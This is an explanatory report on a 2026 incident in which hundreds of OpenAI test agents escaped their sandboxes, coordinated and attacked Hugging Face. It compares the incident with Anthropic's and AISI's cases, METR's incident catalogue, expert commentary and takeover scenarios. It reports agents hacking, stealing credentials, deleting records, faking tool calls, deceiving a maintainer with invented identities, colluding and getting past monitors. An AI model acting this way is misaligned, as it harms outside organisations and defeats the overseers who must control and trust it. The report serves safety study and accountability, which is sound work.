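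Much of the July agents' behavior looks like reward-seeking. Their mistaken belief about the grader shaped almost everything they did, even when they already had a correct flag. An agent that wanted only to complete the task as OpenAI intended would have had no reason to fake a break-in.

Reward-seeking does not easily explain why some agents agreed to ruin their own runs to help others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused, unless it thought it had already failed. Some did think so, but EARLY[big] still had a very large budget and recognised that it might be giving up a chance to pass. Training in teamwork may explain this better, since it rewarded agents for helping one another.

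## How the incident compares with other recorded cases

In 2026, models from Anthropic and Google also broke into other companies' systems, and during a British government test an Anthropic model tried to trick a real programmer into accepting malicious code. None of these cases is known to have involved anything like 700 agents. But as in the July attack, the agents in the Anthropic and British cases were stuck on a hacking test, could reach the internet, and were running without their usual safeguards.

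### METR's catalogue

METR (2025) had planned to start tracking unintended model behaviour systematically in 2026, and it published a catalogue of incidents with its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR adds cases as it finds them, but the total was still 44 in late July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

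| Where METR found the cases | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| METR's own tests of what models can do | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It believes most of the cases from public documents happened while people were using the agents for real work.

METR scores each case on two scales, defined in its *Progress Report March* (2026). Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended, for example by breaking out of a sandbox or using resources it was not meant to have. Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or hide what it had done, such as lying to the user or erasing evidence. An agent could score high on one scale and low on the other, for example if it broke out of its sandbox but openly reported it, or if it stayed in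 its sandbox but invented its results.

Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Agents in the bottom tier stayed within the bounds of their task. Those higher up got around routine security or monitoring, and those at the top resisted people who were actively investigating them or trying to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, then ranks the cases within each tier. It scores overreach by how hard the same feat would have been for a human, and deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. Opus 4.7 is an awkward choice of grader because seven of the cases come from its own system card.

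In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, its deception could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. But no agent managed to disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had been using it.

### Break-ins by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. It described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth incident, from January.

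All four happened in tests that the same outside partner, Irregular, had built. Claude had to find a flag on a fictional company's machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits.

In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 found the fictional company's setup instructions for new employees, which included installing a Python package that did not exist. Claude realised that the company's computers would install a malicious package published under that name. It reasoned that this would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

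Claude needed an email address to publish the package on PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed, and it needed a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to find money for a number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. Claude stole that company's credentials and used them to get into its database.

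In another test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional one in four separate runs, so it attacked the real one. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It obtained credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of customer or business data. According to Anthropic's September account, it also deleted records.

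An unreleased Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. But when Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack.

#### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, because Claude seemed to believe that nothing it attacked was real. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

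Anthropic had by then restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. With stronger evidence that the internet was real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence left no doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was reckless in pursuing its task.

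These experiments suggest that an agent's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what would change its behaviour, but outsiders could not run similar ones on OpenAI's locked research model. Still, the July agents had less of an excuse than Mythos 5, since several had recognised that Hugging Face was outside their task.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found its own case a week after OpenAI's announcement. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

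They found that agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, which began on 25 July, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer refused the change.

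The agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for using the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. This is the closest known parallel outside OpenAI to the July message board. In both cases, the agents were supposed to be working separately.

Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) and 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%). The gap is hard to interpret because agents that found another agent's accounts and instructions may have misbehaved only because of them.

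AISI's account of the causes resembles OpenAI's. The agents were persistent, and badly written instructions led some of them to believe that they could not solve the exercise within the rules. But other agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed to solve it as intended, so fixing impossible tasks would probably not have prevented every violation.

### Other developers

OpenAI has disclosed more cases since July. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reported six in September, including one in which an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to OpenAI's report on an agent that used DNS, the internet's address lookup system, to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three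 minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the run. Rein also links to a Wall Street Journal report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known breakout by a Google model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases and raises the question of whether the leading developers have crossed the same threshold of capability. Anthropic found its cases because it went looking after OpenAI's announcement, and one of them was already six months old, so a shared threshold may not be why the cases became known so close together.

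Anthropic has also tested whether training could produce this behaviour in its own models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on, then put it in simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated outside companies. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not go as far. The whole setting was artificial, with another language model generating the result of every command. Still, the experiment is evidence that faulty training tasks can lead to this kind of attack in models other than OpenAI's.

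### Where the July attack falls on METR's scales

METR is not known to have scored the Hugging Face attack. The assessment below applies METR's published descriptions of the scales to the evidence from July, and METR's own graders might score the attack differently.

The attack would rank near the top for overreach, because the agents escaped their sandboxes and took control of another company's clusters. But the top tier is for agents that resist people trying to stop them. The July agents had tried to keep their access, but when Hugging Face cut them off, they do not seem to have understood that anyone was fighting back.

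Deception is harder to score. The faked tool calls go beyond anything in METR's 44 cases, and the score would be very high if the agents had used them to hide the attack. But the known fakes were small tests meant to fool the scorer, not people. The AISI agent that invented people and rewrote its own history to win over a maintainer was more deceptive towards humans than almost any agent in the July attack.

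A single point on the chart would also leave out how many agents took part, how long they kept going and how much damage they did, because the scales do not measure these. The July attack differed most from earlier cases in those respects.

### What was new in July

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 1,200 on the message board, about 700 in the attack | 7 runs, each agent working alone | 10 runs |
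| Duration | 8 to 13 July | About 10 to 34 hours a run | 25 to 28 July |
| Way onto the internet | Weaknesses in a package server | A connection left open by mistake | A connection that AISI had allowed |
| Contact between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files | None found | Public notes and shared accounts on GitHub |
| Effect on outsiders | Control of clusters, stolen credentials, private code and data | Stolen credentials and data, some deleted records | No known harm |

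The clearest difference is the number of agents. Defense One's *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calling the July attack "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases. Measured by number of agents, it was two orders of magnitude larger than the Anthropic case, with 700 attackers compared with seven.

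The attack also lasted longer because it did not depend on any one agent. Anthropic's incidents ended when the run ended or the model gave up. At OpenAI, when one agent stopped, others could continue from what it had posted. AISI's agents did something similar with a few accounts, but they had nothing like the board's division of labour.

The public first learned in July that AI agents had harmed an outside company, but Claude had already broken into real organisations in January and April without anyone noticing. The intrusion at Hugging Face went much deeper than any Anthropic has described, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. One Anthropic case was worse in that Opus 4.7 deleted a company's records, whereas Hugging Face found no lasting changes to its customers' models, datasets or apps.

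The July agents also needed more skill than Claude did. Claude reached the internet through an open connection and got into its targets with basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of a closed network, and twice took over its package server through previously unknown flaws.

### The Frontier Risk Report after July

Two months earlier, METR had warned in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that agents inside AI companies might soon become much harder to control. The report covers 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally.

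METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It looked at what agents could do, whether they might try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

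The July attack was not quite a rogue deployment in this sense, because OpenAI had launched the agents itself. They are not known to have started more copies of themselves on the machines they took over. But nobody had given them permission to form a network or attack other companies, and OpenAI did not know for days that they had done so.

Most of METR's conclusions fit what happened. It had found that agents often deceived or overreached when their tasks were hard, but knew of no case outside artificial tests of an agent doing something extreme to gain lasting power. The July agents were trying to get passing scores. METR had also found agents weak at stealth and at anticipating opponents, and the agents on the board wrote down almost all their plans. Most of the attacking agents disappeared when their runs ended on 12 July, which suggests the group was not robust.

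The July attack weakened the case for relying on monitoring. METR had found that the companies' monitors varied in quality but caught many instances of bad behaviour. In one exercise, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also had access to the researcher's notes. This suggests that monitoring can work better on agents that reason in writing, as the July agents did, but OpenAI was not running its monitors on those agents' tests. Anthropic had a similar gap. After a company-wide effort to improve security in the spring, it admitted in August that it had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

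A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reviewing finished runs would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated.

METR's assessment had limits. Companies could withdraw without the public finding out, and could remove private information about themselves. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and did not consider central. METR also could not have tested the research model behind most of the July attack, because OpenAI began training it on 11 June, nearly three months after the assessment period ended. METR tentatively plans another assessment for late 2026.

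### Why the number of cases says little about how common they are

METR's catalogue of 44 cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has counted the runs in which an agent could have misbehaved and did not. METR also chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they looked the most interesting, after it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Of the 44 cases, 25 (57%) involved both overreach and deception, but the share among all misbehaving agents may differ.

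Developers also differ in how much they publish. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic and none from Google or Meta. A company that publishes nothing contributes no public cases, so these counts do not show that Anthropic's models misbehave most. METR says it cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

Even where there is a denominator, it can give very different impressions:

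- AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12.
- Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500.
- Its wider search found 7 in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million.

AISI's figure is thousands of times higher than Anthropic's, but the two are not comparable measures of how dangerous the agents were. AISI counted both attempted and successful attacks in runs of a single hacking exercise with open internet access. Anthropic's wider search included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking. None of these searches measured the most useful figure, which would be the share of agents that attack outsiders when they are stuck on a task and can get online.

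Searches also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search overlooked the January incident because it left out some runs with internet access. The company discovered the omission in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model sorted the complaints by type and severity. It rated 79% as negligible or minor and 121 as severe, and classified 237 as unauthorised access. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people who are annoyed with an agent are more likely to post about it.

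Collections built from news reports can also repeat a developer's first explanation after it is out of date. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the break-ins by Anthropic's models to badly configured tests. The entry is dated 1 September, a day after Anthropic said the models' own behaviour was also to blame.

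The true number of incidents is probably far above METR's total of 44. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a late-September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may turn out to be minor.

Controlled tests can measure how often a model takes harmful actions, but only in the situation they reproduce. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the result doesn't show how often they would attack a company they believed was real.

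## How researchers interpret the incident

Researchers disagree more about what the July incident predicts than about what the agents did. Some see it as a step towards AI that people cannot control, while others see it as the result of a badly built test environment. Most of the security specialists commented in July or early August, when the public account was still that the models had gone looking for answers.

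### Cotra's warning about loss of control

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, published a personal essay within days of the August report. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* lists what surprised her: the number of agents, the several message boards, the agents that volunteered to end their runs early, the falsified records, and the agents' interest in the scorer rather than the answers. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said the investigators did not know until the last visit to OpenAI whether the agents' holds and vetoes had any effect or were just "weird play-acting".

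She wrote that the attack "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", by a route that starts with agents taking over the AI company itself. The percentage is a position on a scale from the reward hacking that researchers knew about six months earlier (0) to a takeover (100), not a probability or a date. Another jump as large as the one from that reward hacking to the July attack could therefore be enough for a takeover.

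Her scale mainly concerns what agents are inclined to do: how many act together, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their aims are, and how much they deceive. In the interview, she described how their aims had become more ambitious and long-term. A year earlier, a typical reward hack took minutes. The most ambitious cases in METR's spring report took hours. In one of them, a model accidentally crashed the service that supplied its tasks and tried to hack into METR to restore it. The July projects ran for about five days, and some would have needed weeks.

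Nobody can check the 50%, because the scale has no units. It is easy to count 700 agents, but much harder to say how far 700 cheating agents are from a group that controls a company. The steps Cotra expects are easier to argue about:

1. Agents set up a rogue deployment inside an AI company. She expects the most advanced agents to be able to do this within about six months of her essay.
2. They recruit newer models as the company trains them, and weaken the systems meant to detect them.
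3. The company hands more of its work to AI, so the group gradually gains control of its operations and of future models.
4. By then governments and armed forces depend on those models.

The agents Cotra studied did not complete the first step. She thinks they lacked permission to launch more agents and probably would have launched them if they could, since they were always short of budget. The agents that became administrators of an OpenAI cluster on 19 July may have had that permission. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, pointed out in a passage that Platformer quoted that the public evidence does not rule out a rogue deployment at that point, though he doubts there was one.

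Cotra also interprets OpenAI's timeline to mean that the agents of 19 July found the old messages and swapped their targets for easier ones, which the earlier agents had tried and failed to do. If she is right, agents running on a different model finished the earlier group's project after that group had been shut down.

She believes the July attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". The agents did difficult things but hardly tried to hide them from people, and they happened to attack an outside company that could raise the alarm. Hugging Face was not very important to their plans. If they had attacked only OpenAI's systems, the public might never have heard about the incident.

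Since July, however, developers have disclosed other incidents that they found through monitoring or by searching old records, so a warning does not have to come from a victim. But nobody knows how many incidents those searches missed.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is most worried about the agents' cooperation. In *Import AI 471* (2026), he argues that people are much worse than AI systems at coordinating. The July agents' speed is the stronger support for his argument, because hundreds of them changed projects within hours. But they did not always coordinate well. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another kept filling a shared queue on Hugging Face and had ignored its requests to pause.

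### OpenAI's account

OpenAI also treats the attack as serious, calling it a "warning shot". It disagrees with Cotra mainly about how much it would help to improve tasks, training and safeguards. It blames the attack on reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals, in tests that ran without its usual safeguards.

Cotra agrees that the impossible tasks were important. Patel suggested that a hacking test might by itself have made the models more willing to break rules. She replied that the investigators had found no particular evidence for this, and that OpenAI had described an agent breaking out of its sandbox during an impossible biology task. She would still want to repeat the July test with other kinds of impossible task before dismissing the idea.

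The safeguards protect people only from models whose operators use them. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face quoted in Defense One, wrote that companies can add such safeguards to the models they serve, but that it is harder to impose them in advance on everyone who uses open-source models. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, expects criminals to get models as capable as OpenAI's research model, without any safeguards, and tell them to make money by any means necessary.

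The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI is treating a deeper problem as a practical engineering problem. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz argued that developers must change how they train models, and added, "We do not know how to do that." Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's spending on safeguards in a later post on thezvi, Mowshowitz's newsletter, but repeated the objection.

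Both posts came out before OpenAI's August report, in which the company puts much of the blame on training and promises to reward models for stopping when a task is broken. The objection still has force, because OpenAI has not shown that the new training works. Other labs have this problem too. Platformer reports that every model in one study by the UK's AI Security Institute cheated at least some of the time. It also quotes Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic: "No lab has a robust solution".

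### A security failure

Many security specialists blamed the sandbox. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face rogue AI agent attack*, by solomonh, quotes Jake Williams of IANS Research: "A system is either ‘highly isolated’ or it is not." Williams argued that a company that says a model escaped has built its sandbox wrongly. In the same article, Abby Kearns, who runs the software security company Active State, noted that the agents got out through a package tool and entered Hugging Face through a dataset pipeline, both ordinary infrastructure.

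Several researchers also thought the word "rogue" was misleading. "It's not gone rogue," Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. In Luta Security's *OpenFace*, Katie Moussouris, who founded a security company, described the attack as "a model doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated". She called for better containment and detection during tests, and for a duty to notify anyone affected by an escape.

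These specialists were right about how the harm became possible, and OpenAI's August report strengthened their case. Before the report, they did not know that the agents had shared a login or that staff had let a test continue after an alarm. Stephen Casper of Harvard had guessed in July that monitoring was poor, after OpenAI announced that it had started assessing an agent's whole sequence of actions.

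The agents departed from their instructions, which ruled out every route except exploiting one flaw. Several of them wrote that Hugging Face was off limits. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American in July that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay". He accepted the word "rogue" for behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, without implying that the model had malicious goals of its own.

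*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier, 2026) compares the models to genies that grant a wish in a way nobody wanted, because human language never specifies a goal completely. The comparison explains why stricter instructions cannot cover everything, but it fits the July incident less well. Schneier assumed that the model did not understand the difference between solving the task and stealing a solution, whereas many of the agents did understand it, and the instructions were clear on the relevant point.

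Better isolation would also have solved only part of the problem. A sandbox with no outside connection would have protected Hugging Face, and separate package servers would have prevented the message board. But an agent could still have tried to fake its tool calls in a completely sealed sandbox. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that relying on secure test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She compared the agents to students who steal an answer key, then try to find and replace the surveillance footage that could expose them.

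The computer scientist Cal Newport does not find it fundamentally surprising that a hacking system would hack, and he blames OpenAI's sloppiness. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had used "increasingly aggressive training methods" to catch up with Anthropic and had received warnings of a possible "breakaway hacking incident". If the report is correct, it supports both the charge of carelessness and Cotra's view that the agents' motives came from training.

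#### Who is to blame if the model "went rogue"?

Some objections to the word "rogue" are about responsibility. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the word lets OpenAI blame the model for a failed experiment. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main American computer crime law, and how the case differed from the Morris Worm, a student's experimental program that escaped in 1988 and spread across the early internet. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, gave Straight Arrow one possible answer, that the offence requires someone to break in knowingly.

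Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that a company can be responsible for a model it does not fully control. This seems right, because a company that knows it can't predict what a model will do has more reason to isolate the model properly.

### The suspicion of publicity

OpenAI titled its July statement as if it and Hugging Face were partners dealing with a security incident. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) quotes Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, calling it a "masterclass in branding and marketing". She thought OpenAI had underplayed what it had done rather than invented the attack, and that the press was discussing the models' abilities when it should have been discussing the company's conduct.

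Heather Ceylan, head of information security at the software company Box, found the story "a little too clean" because it let OpenAI show off a frightening capability while appearing responsible. Williams suggested that the whole account might be a marketing ploy, or that OpenAI might have emphasised the unreleased model to keep the US government from restricting the models it was already selling.

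Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave the bluntest reply to the claim that the incident was a PR stunt. Weiß (2026), in *Natürlich war es kein PR-Stunt* ("Of course it wasn't a PR stunt"), quotes him pointing out that "Our product sometimes goes out of control and commits multiple felonies" is not a marketing pitch. His argument is persuasive but not decisive, because AI companies sometimes advertise how dangerous their models are.

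Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police and announced it before it knew who was responsible, so OpenAI did not choose when the story came out. This is the strongest reply to the suspicion that OpenAI's account was marketing. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* had advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account as marketing until someone independent corroborated it. Hugging Face's records and Wijk and colleagues' reading of the transcripts have since provided much of that corroboration.

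The milder complaint about presentation is better supported, because OpenAI's July statement was misleading about how the company had discovered the attack. The suspicion would be more serious if messages showed that OpenAI had known about the break-in before 16 July and kept quiet, but nothing published so far suggests that it did.

### Does behaviour in a test predict behaviour in use?

The SANS Internet Storm Center stressed that a test with safeguards deliberately turned off does not show how the models normally behave. OpenAI's follow-up tests under production conditions support this.

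Patel asked Cotra why a model would care so much about its score in a test, when only training changes the model. She replied that an AI that tried hard only in training would be useless as a product, so its developers would discard it and train again until they had one that also tried hard elsewhere. Habits that helped the model succeed in training should therefore also appear in tests and in ordinary use.

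This argument explains effort better than it explains cheating, because developers want products that work hard and have strong reasons to remove dishonest ones. They don't fully succeed, since METR's catalogue includes many cases from real work. The best evidence would come from agents that customers leave running for days, with all the usual safeguards on, on tasks that turn out to be impossible. Cotra's case would be much weaker if such agents almost never attacked anything outside their task. If these attacks became more common with each new model, it would be hard to keep blaming the test conditions.

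### Did the agents have aims beyond passing?

Scott Alexander, in the blog essay *The Hugging Face Incident*, suggests that training gives an agent goals at several levels, which are to succeed at the current task, to do the kinds of thing that brought success before, and to gain abilities that would help with almost any task. Cotra sees the last of these in July, and points out that agents worked hard to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group, often without a specific plan for it. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as information, access and resources.

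The agents' willingness to help one another is the other main evidence. OpenAI quotes one that admitted its own task would not benefit from helping another agent, then added, "Yet collective may yield generic route if someone frees time." Its reasons for helping were partly generous and partly the chance of getting something useful in return. Patel suggested that training which rewards a group of agents together could produce this behaviour. Cotra noted that agents tended to take a risk when it would help the others a lot and to refuse when it would help only a little.

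Most of these wider aims still seem to have served the test. Nearly all the agents sampled at the height of the attack were seeking information about the scorer, and far fewer mentioned helping others. Some critics reject any talk of aims, and Newport calls the idea of malicious intent in a language model nonsensical. Cotra's argument doesn't depend on malice. She uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion of whether treating something as if it had goals helps predict what it does. It helped in July, because anyone who knew only that the agents were looking for a flag would have wrongly expected them to stop once they had it.

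OpenAI may already have the most useful evidence on whether the agents had aims beyond passing the test. The case for wider aims would be much stronger if its logs from 13 to 19 July show agents launching copies of themselves, or keeping access that could not help with any test. If agents with administrator rights only went back to their targets, the aim of passing the test would explain nearly everything they did.

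### Would stronger models hide better?

Cotra finds it reassuring that the agents took so little notice of people, but doubts this will last. The same kind of model can act as a therapist or give advice about a difficult parent, so it has learned a lot about how people think. She believes the agents concentrated on an automated judge because the ExploitGym paper described one. If the paper had described people checking the results, as METR's staff do in their own tests, she thinks the agents would have put the same effort into deceiving them. The agents might have read staff messages to see whether anyone had noticed them, and told one another to keep quiet.

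Some evidence supports this. Agents searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their test, and in the British case an Anthropic model invented people to win over a programmer. However, the agents that took over OpenAI's cluster on 19 July acted so conspicuously that they set off an alarm, even though they had more access and more to lose.

Patel had expected a conspiracy of AIs to collapse as soon as one of them told a human, but admitted after the investigation that this was wrong. Patel now thinks copies of one model with nearly the same instructions provide little check on one another. OpenAI does quote one agent that saw others running commands on Hugging Face's servers and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won’t." But no agent is known to have warned a person.

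Training could also accidentally make models better at hiding their cheating. Cotra warns against simply deleting the training runs in which a monitor catches a model cheating. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs, openly in 60 and secretly in 40, and the monitor catches 90% of the open cases and 10% of the secret ones. Deleting the caught runs leaves 6 open cases and 36 secret ones. The secret share has risen from 40% to 86%, and training rewards the runs that remain. She would rather companies fix the tasks that rewarded cheating.

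Researchers could test Cotra's prediction by repeating the July set-up in a sealed environment, with one group of agents reading that a program would judge their work and another reading that people would. If the second group started hiding its activity from people, that would suggest the agents acted openly in July only because of what they had happened to read. If the second group was just as careless as the first, researchers would have more reason to expect another clear warning. OpenAI would have to unlock the research model for an exact repeat, which Cotra thinks would be worth the risk under much tighter security.

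## Independent investigations and the changes companies made

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR published a post titled *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. (A propensity is something a model tends to do, rather than something it can do.) METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the worst cases of agent misbehaviour and trace their causes. The next day OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research were assessing its agents' behaviour, but that assessment covered much less than METR had proposed.

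### What METR proposed

METR's list of publications, *Updates*, describes the problem as agents taking "sophisticated actions in violation of human intent". According to The Decoder, under the proposal companies would systematically log such incidents, and the most serious ones would lead to a deeper investigation, which independent researchers would run or at least review in depth.

The notes that agents left one another in May were probably too minor for a full investigation, but the OpenAI staff who rebuilt the package server in July could have learned from a log entry that agents in separate sandboxes had been communicating for weeks. It also matters who decides which incidents are serious, because a company that decides alone can avoid an investigation by rating its own incident as minor.

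A harmful action alone does not show why a model took it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, notes that researchers investigating alarming behaviour have mostly found harmless explanations. But a harmless explanation can also be wrong. Anthropic first blamed its models' break-ins mainly on an operational failure, then withdrew that explanation after restarting one of the models with altered evidence.

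METR therefore wants investigators to examine causes as well as events, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would reliably remove the cause. To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models themselves and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar behaviour.

For the most thorough investigations, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers retrain a model without part of its training data and see how it differs. At OpenAI, researchers could remove tasks like the one that rewarded an agent for copying a hidden software library, then check whether the new model still probes its sandbox as often. Retraining would be expensive, though a smaller model might be enough for a first test.

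METR also acknowledges in its post that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could get the basic facts to the public sooner.

### What the August investigation got

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues was of the narrower kind.

| METR's proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|
| Independent researchers lead or review the investigation | Three outsiders did their own analysis, but OpenAI staff retrieved the data |
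| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI |
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the internal research model; GPT-5.6 Sol served mainly as an analysis tool |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering slightly over 90% of activity on the board |
| Interviews with staff | Nine OpenAI researchers |
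| Search the training data | No |
| Ablation tests | No |
| Agents' reasoning, deception and collusion | Yes |
| Whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern | No |
| Whether agents would have done something worse | No |
| How training produced the behaviour | No |
| Whether the planned fixes would work | No |

The evidence for OpenAI's claim that new training will help therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own work. Advisers chosen by OpenAI, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings.

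### Voluntary access and its limits

Supporters of voluntary access can point out that OpenAI gave outside investigators access during its own investigation, and invited them back when their data had large gaps. A company that feared a hostile report might have refused.

The objection is that a company is not fully open to scrutiny if it sets the investigation's scope and can redact the report, especially when it already knows a good deal about what happened, as OpenAI did. A company that never invites outside investigators risks much less embarrassment than one that does.

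Wijk and colleagues reply that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and they consider OpenAI's cooperation a strong precedent. These are good reasons to accept limited access rather than none, but they don't make the access sufficient. Companies and investigators could reduce the problem by agreeing on terms before an incident, when neither side knows which dates or questions will be embarrassing.

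The terms had at least improved since June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about that test. In August, the investigators could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions.

### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's August report sets out a plan under four heads: isolation, monitoring of reasoning, alignment training and incident response. Much of it appears under the label "Changes made", but the text often describes unfinished work, such as tools that OpenAI "is developing". Going by the wording of the report and the blog post published with it, the plan stood as follows on 26 August:

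| Part of the plan | In force, according to OpenAI | In progress or promised |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | High-risk code must run in virtual machines, behind two separate layers of network controls; it can reach online material only through a controlled service | Tighter limits on connections from other research; safer versions of shared services; constant testing of the defences by OpenAI's own models |
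| Monitoring of reasoning | Required for all training and tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools; the most severe alerts reach staff at any hour | Monitoring of every model connected to tools; automatic shutdown if staff do not respond |
| Alignment training | Some new methods already in use for the next generation of models | Wider use of rewards for stopping safely; training to distrust unauthorised instructions; set levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene in a training run |
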